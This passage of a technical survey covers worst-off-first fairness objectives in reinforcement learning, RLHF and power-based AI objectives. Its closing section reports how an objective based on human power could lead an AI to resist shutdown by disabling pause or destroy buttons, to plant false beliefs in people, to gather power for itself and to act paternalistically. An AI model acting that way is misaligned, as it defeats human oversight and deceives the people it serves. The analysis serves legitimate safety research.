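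The symmetry condition is hard to meet when the recipients are people, because it requires that nobody be more likely than anyone else to start in a bad state. If the designer already knows that some patients are sicker than others, the condition fails, and maximizing the average can leave the sicker patients badly off.

### One reward model per group

Developers often tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn a high predicted reward, while a penalty keeps it close to its original version. If people disagree, a single reward model learns a blend of their preferences in which larger groups count for more.

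Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the max-min objective to this setting. With one reward function $r_u$ for each group $u$, they look for the language model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method has four steps:

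1. Assign each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each group's reward model on its raters' comparisons, and repeat from step 1 until the groups are stable.
3. Estimate every group's average reward under the current language model and find the lowest.
4. Update the language model on that group's reward, then return to step 3.

Steps 3 and 4 treat each group as a recipient and train on the one that is currently worst off. This kind of training can cycle, as explained in the section on games.

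Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far a model trained on one pooled reward falls short of a model tuned for a single group. The bound, which they call an impossibility result, is larger for groups with unusual preferences and for groups that supply few of the raters. When groups disagree, however, any single language model, including the max-min model, falls short of tailored ones. The result is therefore an argument against pooling, but it does not show that max-min closes the gap.

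Their small test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80 per cent preferred positive reviews, and the rest preferred short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. Each dataset had two groups of 30 training raters with opposing preferences, and the clustering sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. On one dataset, a single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the model predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

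The next table shows how often GPT-4 rated each tuned model's answers above the original model's, first by group A's preferences and then by group B's. Group B is the minority in the last row.

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5; 60.0 | 54.5; 56.0 | 57.8; 55.6 |
| One reward model, raters 1:1 | 56.0; 52.0 | 53.7; 54.0 | 55.9; 52.6 |
| One reward model, raters 10:1 | 55.1; 45.1 | 54.0; 46.0 | 56.0; 45.0 |

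Max-min training kept both groups' win rates above 50 per cent on every dataset, while the pooled model trained on lopsided data left the minority worse off than the original model did. But MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned its reward models from evenly divided raters, so the best comparison is with the 1:1 row, where its advantage for the worse-served group is 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. Much of the improvement over the last row may therefore come from balanced data. All three advantages are smaller than the standard error of a single win rate, which is about 7 points with only 50 test prompts.

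A deeper problem is that the method compares rewards across groups. The preference model behind RLHF uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 5 to every reward in one group's model changes none of its predictions. But the added reward makes that group look better off, so the max-min step gives that group no weight.

### Reusing models that already exist

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, address both this problem and the cost of training. They start with one language model $\pi_k$ tuned for each objective or group, and from each reward they subtract the highest penalized reward that any model could achieve on the same prompt:

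$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r_k(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

Adding a constant to a group's rewards now makes no difference. The normalized reward minus the penalty equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$, so the worst-off group is the one whose tailored model differs most from the shared model. This changes the meaning of "worst off", since a group that every model would serve badly gets no special priority.

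The max-min solution has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k},$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1. Wang and colleagues find them by sampling responses from the original model and shifting weight step by step, much as the weight player does. This needs no further reinforcement learning.

Multiplying probabilities favours compromises. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The first group's model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19, and the second group's gives 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.52, so the shared model chooses the third response, which both groups find tolerable, 52 per cent of the time. A lottery between the two models would choose it only 19 per cent of the time.

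Wang and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous. The score is each method's lowest win rate against the original model across these three objectives, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With the stronger penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, MPO scored 53.1, an equal-weight combination of the three tuned models scored 50.0, and MaxMin-RLHF scored 46.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scores were 46.3, 44.8 and 44.6, so by this measure all three methods did worse than the original model.

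The recipients in this test are qualities of a response, not groups of people. The method also requires the groups to be defined in advance and keeps every tuned model in memory, so its memory use grows with the number of groups.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) extends the reuse of tuned models to a family of welfare functions that runs from the weighted sum to the minimum. The designer sets a target $c$, and the method looks for a model whose list of average rewards is as close as possible to the set of lists that meet the target. Each step solves an ordinary weighted-sum problem, with weights given by the direction from the current list to the nearest point in that set. For policy C, with returns (3, 4, 5), and a target of 5 for everyone, the shortfalls are 2, 1 and 0, so the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If tuned models for the separate objectives exist, their weighted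 product solves each weighted-sum problem, so almost no further training is needed.

The outcome matches max-min only if $c$ is close to the max-min value, which the designer does not know in advance. Policies B and C meet a target of 3, but A does not. With a target of 10, the distances are 8.1 for A, 9.9 for B and 10.5 for C, so the method selects A, which has the lowest minimum.

Xiong and Singh also let groups weight the objectives differently. One version searches for a model that meets every group's target, and another minimizes a combined measure of the groups' distances from their targets.

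### Comparing ranks instead of rewards

Another way to handle incomparable rewards is to rank the chosen policy against the alternatives for each recipient. Alamdari and colleagues call a policy $q$-quantile fair if every recipient likes it at least as much as a fraction $q$ of all policies, measured by volume in the polytope of visit frequencies. Rescaling a recipient's rewards does not change this fraction. Maximizing the lowest fraction across recipients applies max-min to ranks.

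There is provably always a policy that achieves $q = \left(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\right)^{\ell-1}$ for every recipient, where $\ell$ is the number of states times the number of actions. This bound is 0.44 for $\ell = 3$, never falls below $1/e$ (about 0.37), and does not depend on the number of recipients. It is also tight. For example, if there are three actions and each of three recipients dislikes a different one, the best policy picks an action at random, and each recipient prefers it to 4/9 of the alternatives.

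Their algorithm needs the full table of transitions and a linear program whose size depends on the number of states and actions. *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI*, an ICLR 2026 paper, removes that dependence by calling an ordinary policy optimizer as a subroutine. The paper reports fairness competitive with the earlier method, using orders of magnitude less computation and data.

This description of the method in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* comes from a machine-written summary on the website Paper Notes. The method compares a policy only with mixtures of the recipients' individually best policies, because most policies in a large problem are bad for everyone and beating them means little. It samples such mixtures to set a threshold for each recipient, then raises the weight on anyone below their threshold and trains on the weighted reward. The output is a lottery over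 the resulting policies.

In a test with ten recipients and five warehouses to monitor, the new method took about ten minutes on a laptop, while the earlier one took two hours on a 32-core server. The new method had higher Nash welfare (0.70 against 0.65) but slightly less equal returns. Every recipient did better than under the earlier method except the one with the lowest return, which matters if the goal is to protect the worst off.

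The stated number of rounds is $\log(n+1)/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 240 training runs for ten recipients and a tolerance of 0.1. The search for the best threshold multiplies this number. So many runs are feasible for a small simulation but not for a large language model.

### What a group average hides

Group methods protect the worst-off group, which may not include the worst-off person. Suppose one group's members get returns of 9, 9 and 0, and another's get 5, 5 and 5. The group averages are 6 and 5, so all the weight goes to the second group, although the person with a return of 0 is in the first. Merging groups makes this worse. The objective is max-min over people when each person is their own group, and it becomes the plain average when everyone is in one group.

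Chakraborty and colleagues' argument against pooled reward models also applies within each group. A group's reward model blends its members' preferences, so it misrepresents a minority within the group. Clustering doesn't necessarily fix this. If three raters in 60 have unusual preferences and the designer asks for two clusters, the algorithm will probably put them in whichever cluster is the closer fit, and they will hardly affect that cluster's reward model. In the tests, the number of clusters matched the number of groups the experimenters had created.

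Group averages hide less inequality when the groups are smaller. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) considers every combination of $d$ attributes, such as age band and neighbourhood, which gives $2^d$ overlapping groups. It reduces max-min over these groups to ordinary reinforcement learning plus a search for the worst-off group, without listing every group. With 20 attributes there are about a million groups, but the logarithmic factor in the data bound is only 15.

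In that paper, a group's return is the total reward its members collect, not their average. If rewards are never negative, a subgroup can't have a higher total than the group that contains it, so the objective favours small groups even when their members are doing well. Dividing by group size would avoid this, but the returns of very small groups would be harder to estimate.

Treating each person as a separate group removes the averaging within groups, but one person may supply only a few comparisons. The reward model would then be mostly noise, and the max-min step might choose the person whose reward was most underestimated.

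### Policies written as programs

These methods all adjust numerical parameters. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) instead had language models write the policy as a Python program. One program controls all the agents. It takes the full state and each agent's ID number as input, so it can give different agents different jobs.

The system has two levels. At the inner level, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a program and revises it based on how it performs. At the outer level, Claude Opus 4.6 acts as a coding agent and rewrites the inner level's prompts, feedback, helper functions and number of revisions. It keeps a change only if the resulting program scores higher on test runs set aside for this purpose. The score is either the total return per step or the lowest average return of any agent.

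The main test was Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from the previous section, with ten agents and 1,000 steps. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1. The table gives averages over two runs, except for the starting point, which uses Gallego's earlier hand-designed prompts.

| Program writer and objective | Total per step | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, starting point | 1.93 | −159 |
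| Gemini, sum | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini, max-min | 3.16 | 290 |
| Sonnet, starting point | 0.86 | −151 |
| Sonnet, sum | 3.12 | −196 |
| Sonnet, max-min | 2.57 | 179 |

Under the sum objective, the programs assigned some agents to clean permanently, and those agents ended with large losses. Under max-min with Gemini, the worst-off agent got 290, against an average of 316. The total fell by only 1 per cent with Gemini and by 18 per cent with Sonnet.

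The difference came from rotation. In three of the four max-min runs, the outer agent added to the prompt a schedule that assigned duties by agent number and time, so everyone took a turn at cleaning. In the fourth, all agents switched together between cleaning and eating, depending on how dirty the river was. The outer agent's instructions did not mention rotation and were the same in the four runs that maximized the sum, but none of those runs included a fairness mechanism.

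In FEN's tests, agents trained directly on the minimum learned almost nothing, because a single action rarely changes it. A language model that reads the rules of the game can propose a complete rota without trial and error. The rota also scales easily, since the same formula works for ten agents or a thousand.

Changing the prompt alone worked less well. With the same budget, a prompt optimizer called GEPA reached a lowest return of 143 with Gemini and −147 with Sonnet. In one Sonnet run, every agent cleaned and none ate, so all agents had the same negative return.

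In Gathering, where four agents share apples that regrow on a timer, maximizing the sum of returns was enough. The lowest return was about 580 with either model, close to the average of about 625. All the agents face the same temptation, and none has to do work that earns it no reward.

The evidence comes from eight runs in one game and four in another, all in small grid worlds and with one outer model. Central control removes the conflict that makes these games hard for separate agents, since no agent can refuse its cleaning shift. The outer agent kept any change that scored higher, however slightly, so some of the gains could be luck. But averages over all the programs written in each round also rose, with the average lowest return reaching about 200 to 275 in the max-min runs. Gallego inspected the final code from all 12 runs for attempts to game the score and found none. A person can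 read a program and see who gets what and when, which is harder with a neural network.

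## What the methods imply for objectives about human power

In most of the experiments so far, the recipients were lanes, computers or groups of raters, and the designer defined their rewards. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want to apply worst-off-first priority to people in general. Their AI system would try to raise each person's power, meaning the ability to reach whatever goals that person might have, with priority for those who have least. They worry that AI systems will otherwise leave people with less and less control. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents the idea with a learning algorithm, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from axioms.

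Helping a single user does not address this worry. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to maximize a user's empowerment, a measure of how strongly a person's actions influence future states. The assistant moved boxes for the user in small simulated grid worlds while a bystander pursued other goals. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions.

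### Individual power in bits

Empowerment does not take goals into account. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals and three time steps. One arrangement gives a person seven switches that affect none of the goals, and another lets the person reach any goal with certainty. Empowerment is 9 bits in the first and 3.7 bits in the second, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment would choose the switches.

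Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead. A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The capability $C_h^g(s)$ measures how well person $h$ could reach $g$ from state $s$ by trying. It is 1 if $s$ already belongs to $g$, and 0 if the run has ended elsewhere. Otherwise

$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state if $h$ pursues $g$, other people pursue goals of their own, and the AI system follows its policy. Capability is thus the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. Individual power combines all the goals on a list of possible ones:

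$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Leaving aside discounting, a person who can choose among $k$ certain outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to reliability. With $\zeta = 2$, the paper's preferred value, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, and a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in all is worth 0 bits.

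Seven axioms lead to the formula for $I_h$. For example, they require that unreachable goals add no power, that power in unrelated situations adds up, and that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The axioms for capability allow a family of formulas, and the paper uses the simplest.

Everyone's capabilities lie between 0 and 1, so rescaling one person's rewards cannot change the ranking, although it can when people are compared by returns. But comparisons between people depend on the list of goals. The 2026 paper requires only that every state belong to at least one goal on the list, which also keeps $I_h$ from being negative. If one situation satisfies 16 goals on the list, the formula gives 4 bits to a person who can bring about only that situation.

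A person can score without making any choices. Suppose the list has one goal for each state, and the world will pass through three more states whatever the person does. The person then counts as reaching four goals, including the one for the current state, and with little discounting scores 2 bits. This is an inference from the formula. Defining goals only over final states, which the 2025 paper allows, avoids the problem.

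### From individuals to everyone

The aggregate power of all people in a state is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this from the following axioms:

- $P$ depends only on people's power levels, not on who has them, and it rises continuously with each person's power.
- The ranking of two states does not depend on people who have the same power in both.
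- Adding an infinitely powerful person leaves $P$ unchanged.
- If a delay multiplies everyone's capabilities by the same factor, the ranking stays the same.
- $P$ satisfies the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, applied to power. Alternatively, some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to an equally powerful person.
- If there is only one person, power in unrelated situations adds up.

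The first three axioms imply that $P$ is an increasing function of a sum $\sum_h f(I_h)$, where $f$ approaches 0 as power grows without limit. Multiplying all capabilities by a factor adds the same constant to everyone's power, so such shifts must not change the ranking. Only three kinds of $f$ allow this: a straight line, an exponential that rises ever faster, and $-2^{-\xi x}$, which levels off. The paper uses the fifth axiom to select $-2^{-\xi x}$, although the third axiom already rules out the other two because they grow without limit. The last axiom determines the outer logarithm.

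These axioms don't determine how large $\xi$ should be, but they exclude exact max-min, which can stay the same when one person's power rises, and leximin, which is not continuous.

Corollary 4.1 in the paper shows how $\xi$ protects a person's last choice. If $k \le 2^\xi - 1$, then raising $k$ people from 1 bit each to any level cannot make up for reducing one other person's power from 1 bit to 0. Before the change, these $k+1$ people contribute $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$ to the sum, which is at most 1. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits alone contributes 1 and the others still contribute a positive amount, so the sum is higher and $P$ is lower.

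At $\xi = 1$, the value that the 2025 paper uses, the corollary covers only $k = 1$. With two others, if all three people start with two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one person is then left with only one option while the other two go from two options each to five, the sum falls to 1.4, so the system would favour the change.

### How much priority the worst off get

Dividing $P$ by $\xi$ gives

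$$\frac{P}{\xi} = -\frac{1}{\xi}\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

which is the soft minimum of individual power, with sharpness $c = \xi \ln 2$. This reading, and the calculations in the rest of this subsection, are inferences from the formula. By the earlier error bound, $P/\xi$ is at most $\log_2(n)/\xi$ below the lowest individual power among $n$ people. For 8 billion people, that is about $33/\xi$ bits. At $\xi = 1$, the ranking is therefore sure to favour the state with the higher minimum only if the two minimums differ by more than 33 bits, which corresponds to a factor of 8 billion in the number of goals the worst-off person can reach.

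Suppose one person has 1 bit of power and 1,024 others have 2 bits each. Person $h$'s weight is $2^{-\xi I_h}$ divided by the sum of this term over all 1,025 people.

| $\xi$ | Weight on the person with 1 bit | Others covered by Corollary 4.1 | Largest gap below the minimum, 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1 | 33 bits |
| 10 | 50% | 1,023 | 3.3 bits |
| 20 | 99.9% | about 1 million | 1.6 bits |
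| 33 | over 99.99% | about 8.6 billion | 1 bit |

At $\xi = 1$, taking a hundredth of a bit from the worst-off person is worthwhile if each of the others gains slightly more than 0.00002 bits. A small $\xi$ therefore does not prioritize the worst off in a large population. At $\xi = 33$, the corollary implies that gains to everyone else on Earth cannot outweigh the loss of a person's last choice.

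The objective is also a form of alpha-fairness. Let $X_h = 2^{I_h}$ be the effective number of goals that person $h$ can reach. Then $P$ ranks states in the same order as alpha-fairness applied to $X_h$ with $\alpha = 1 + \xi$. The 2025 choice of $\xi = 1$ corresponds to $\alpha = 2$, for which policy A scored highest in the earlier comparison.

Adding a person with finite power always lowers $P$, because it adds a positive term to the sum. If everyone has 10 bits and $\xi = 1$, $P$ is 10 for one person and about −23 for 8 billion. A system that could affect who counts as a person would therefore score higher with fewer people, unless the designer fixes the list of people in advance. The paper lists population ethics and identifying who counts as human as expected problems, but leaves them open.

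### Power over time and the policy rule

The long-term objective adds up the shortage of power over future states and averages over chance:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

The system's discount factor $\gamma_r$ sets the weight of later states. The parameter $\eta > 0$ penalizes power that is uneven over time, and $\rho > 0$ penalizes uncertainty. For $\rho = 1$, and only then, the objective has a Bellman equation. In every state that does not end the run,

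$$2^{-L(s)} = 2^{-\eta P(s)} + \gamma_r\, \mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big].$$

The system then minimizes an ordinary expected sum of costs, where state $s$ has cost $2^{-\eta P(s)}$. With $\eta = 1$, this cost is the exponential loss from the section on leximin, applied to the power levels in one state.

This works because the objective, unlike the minimum of expected returns, compares people within each state and then only takes sums and averages. That makes it similar to the sum of the minimums at each step, but smooth.

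Like that sum, it does not reward taking turns. Suppose two people have power of 1 and 3 bits in one state, and in the next state they either swap or stay the same. $P$ is the same in all these states, so swapping and permanent inequality get the same score. The measure of individual power partly offsets this, because someone who will soon have a turn has better prospects and so more power now.

An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the opposite order, combining each person's power over time before comparing people. In the example, with $\xi = 2$, $\eta = \rho = 1$ and no discounting, swapping scores 0.36 and permanent inequality scores −0.09. With this order, the simple Bellman equation no longer holds when $\xi$ is above 1. The authors chose to compare people first partly because this lets a learner treat the cost as a reward, and partly because it measures everyone's present power.

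Even with $\rho = 1$, the cost depends on the AI system's policy as well as the state, whereas a reward is normally a fixed function of the state. A person in front of a locked door has more power if the system would open it on request. Training that changes the policy therefore changes people's power in such states, and with it the costs that the system is learning to minimize. The paper describes this as performative reinforcement learning, in which the policy affects the reward.

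A further inference from the equations is that the system can lack a reason to do what a person asks. Under the Bellman equation, an action's value depends only on what follows it, but the benefit of carrying out a request comes earlier, when the person can count on it. Suppose the last step of a run is to do A or B for someone, and both leave everyone with the same power. The system then has no reason to do the one the person asked for. If it picks at random, each goal has a capability of 0.5, and with $\zeta = 2$ these two goals give a power of −1 bit, compared with 1 bit if the system reliably did what was asked. Having the system make binding commitments that rule out some of its later actions can solve this. In a similar example in the 2025 paper, the system labels two buttons and binds itself to do what each label says, provided that it expects the person to be rational enough to use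 them.

The policy rule is

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')} \mid s, a\big]\Big)^{-\beta_r}.$$

An action whose long-term score is one bit higher than another's is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely, or 32 times at $\beta_r = 5$. The reason for keeping $\beta_r$ finite is that the measure may miss important aspects of power, and full optimization might then push these to undesirable extremes. Raising $\xi$ undermines this precaution. If a choice ends the run, $\eta = \rho = 1$ and $\xi$ is large, one more bit of power for the single worst-off person raises the score by about $\xi$ bits. At $\xi = 20$ and $\beta_r = 5$, this multiplies the odds by about $2^{100}$. A designer who raises $\xi$ has to lower $\beta_r$ in proportion to keep the same softness.

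A small $\xi$ has the opposite problem. If 8 billion people have 10 bits each and $\xi = 1$, taking all of one person's power lowers $P$ by only about 0.0000002 bits. If a system with $\beta_r = 5$ chose between this and doing nothing, and the choice made no difference to anyone else, it would take the harmful action almost half the time. At $\xi = 20$, the same action would lower $P$ by more than 160 bits.

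### Algorithms and experiments

If the world is small and never returns to an earlier state, the system can compute everything by backward induction, starting from the last states.

For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose learning from simulated runs of a world model in two phases. In phase 1, the system learns how each person would act for each possible goal. It models people as cautious, preparing for the worst action the system could take within its commitments, and as imperfect, choosing better actions more often but not always. The predicted behaviour does not depend on the system's own policy, so this phase can come first. In phase 2, the system learns people's capabilities, the aggregate of their power, and its own policy together.

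The authors expect phase 1 to converge but are less certain about phase 2, where people's power and the policy depend on each other. Even the model of human behaviour can have several solutions if states recur. In an example with one person and two actions, probabilities of 0.52, 0.59 and 0.72 for choosing the better action all satisfy the equations.

The only reported experiment is a small grid world with one AI-controlled robot and one simulated human, who stands behind a locked door. The robot did not know that the human wanted to reach a particular square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment used $\xi = 1$, but with only one human, it did not test priority for the least powerful. The paper also describes a version with neural networks but reports no results for it.

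The 2026 paper has no experiments and leaves scalable algorithms to a follow-up, which searches of preprints up to early December 2026 did not find. The most recent related work found, by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, covers one simulated human in small environments.

Scaling to large populations would be especially hard when $\xi$ is large. The 2025 paper suggests approximating the sum over people from samples. In the example with 1,025 people, a sample of 100 would miss the one person with 1 bit about 90 per cent of the time. At $\xi = 20$, the system would then estimate $P/\xi$ at 1.5 bits instead of 1. A sampling scheme would have to target the least powerful people, which requires some idea of who they are.

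### Errors in estimated power

A learner cannot observe a person's power as it observes returns, because power depends on what would happen if the person pursued goals they may not have. The system infers power from a world model and a model of human behaviour, and more simulated runs only estimate more precisely what those models imply. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point about deployment, writing that power depends on "counterfactual parameters that a log cannot estimate".

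The bound from the section on estimation error still holds. If the system estimates everyone's power to within $e$ bits, relying on those estimates lowers $P/\xi$ by at most $2e$ bits. But $e$ is the largest error for any person, and a loss of 2 bits is a lot for someone who has only 1 bit. The leximin procedures discussed earlier can amplify errors much more.

The weights are far less stable. An error of $e$ bits changes a person's term in the sum by a factor of $2^{\xi e}$, which is about a million at $\xi = 20$ and $e = 1$. A 1-bit error is easy to make. With $\zeta = 2$, estimating that someone reaches each goal 71 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent is enough. An equal error for everyone does no harm, but the model may overestimate some people more than others.

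Suppose person 1 has 1 bit and person 2 has 2 bits, but the system estimates 3 bits for person 1 because it wrongly assumes that person 1 can read the controls. At $\xi = 20$, the system then gives person 2 a million times the weight of person 1, when the ratio should be the reverse.

The 2025 paper's menu example shows how such an error could arise. A person chooses among $k$ options, each of which reaches a different goal, and picks the intended one with probability $e^{\beta_h}/(e^{\beta_h} + k - 1)$, where $\beta_h$ is a rationality parameter. Longer menus offer more goals but cause more mistakes, so the system should offer about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options. The paper suggests that $\beta_h$ usually lies between 3 and 7.

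With $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has 19 options for $\beta_h = 3$ and 147 for $\beta_h = 5$. If the system assumes 5 and the person's true value is 3, it offers 147 options and estimates the person's power at 5.2 bits. The person actually picks the intended option 12 per cent of the time and has 1.1 bits of power, compared with 2.4 bits under the right menu. The system therefore overestimates this person's power by about 4 bits and gives them too little priority. The 2025 paper suggests averaging over uncertain values of $\beta_h$. With equal chances of 3 and 5, the estimate for the long menu falls to 3.8 bits, which is still far above the actual 1.1 bits.

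The 2025 paper also proves an error bound for planning over a limited horizon, but the bound grows without limit as a person's estimated $X_h$ approaches zero. The authors found no formula that meets their requirements and avoids this. The 2026 requirement that every state belong to some goal should help, because it keeps $X_h$ at 1 or above.

Logs of real interactions can provide a partial check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a quantity from how often people reach the goal they pursue and how many of the possible goals an interaction satisfies on average, whether intended or not. If there are four possible goals, people reach theirs 90 per cent of the time, and an interaction satisfies one goal on average, the result is about 1.4 bits out of a possible 2. If people reach their goals no more often than chance, it is 0. The measure would expose power that comes only from watching events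 unfold.

However, the quantity is a lower bound on how much can be inferred about a person's goal from what happens, not on the person's power. It is positive even if people systematically fail to get what they want. Computing it requires knowing which goal people pursued, and an average over all users could hide a group that never succeeds. The paper recommends it for monitoring only, since rewarding a system based on its own measurements would corrupt them.

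### Undesirable incentives

Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective would encourage an AI system to follow instructions, ask for confirmation before irreversible actions and share resources fairly. They concede that it would also create several incentives that may be harmful, most of which come from the system's estimate that an action increases human power.

An objective based on human power can give a system a reason to resist being destroyed. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the system's help. The system decides whether to enable a pause button and a destroy button, and expects the person to use each with a probability of 1 per cent per step. It enables the pause button in most cases but not the destroy button. Even if the chance of destruction is only 0.1 per cent per step, it enables the destroy button only if the person could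 still reach at least 92 goals without the system. If the person could reach only about one goal without the system, it disables the pause button too. The more people depend on the system, the stronger its reason to prevent them from turning it off. The paper suggests having the system plan as if it might break down or turn harmful, which would discourage it from creating such dependence.

The system could also manipulate what people believe about each other. Suppose two people each have one goal and can cooperate or defect. If they predict each other correctly, one defects and reaches their goal for certain, while the other cooperates and succeeds a third of the time. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate and each succeeds three quarters of the time. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the sum inside $P$ is 10 in the first case and about 3.6 in the second. The smaller sum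 scores better, so the system would plant the false beliefs. One proposed fix is a penalty for the difference between what people expect of each other and what they do.

The system may also gain more power than the people it helps, because the objective contains no term for its own power. The 2025 paper gives the example of boxes of switches, most with labels that only the system can read. The system keeps opening boxes, gives people the switches they can use and retains the rest. The paper describes it as debatable whether this is a problem if people also gain power.

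The same reasoning can make the system paternalistic. In an example about a pill that causes a permanent coma, the system provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step.

The authors also warn of "wishful thinking", in which a convenient but inaccurate world model, list of goals or model of human behaviour makes people look more powerful than they are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a system could game the choice of its list of goals. They do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective on its own. Both papers by Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach, including the training of the world model.
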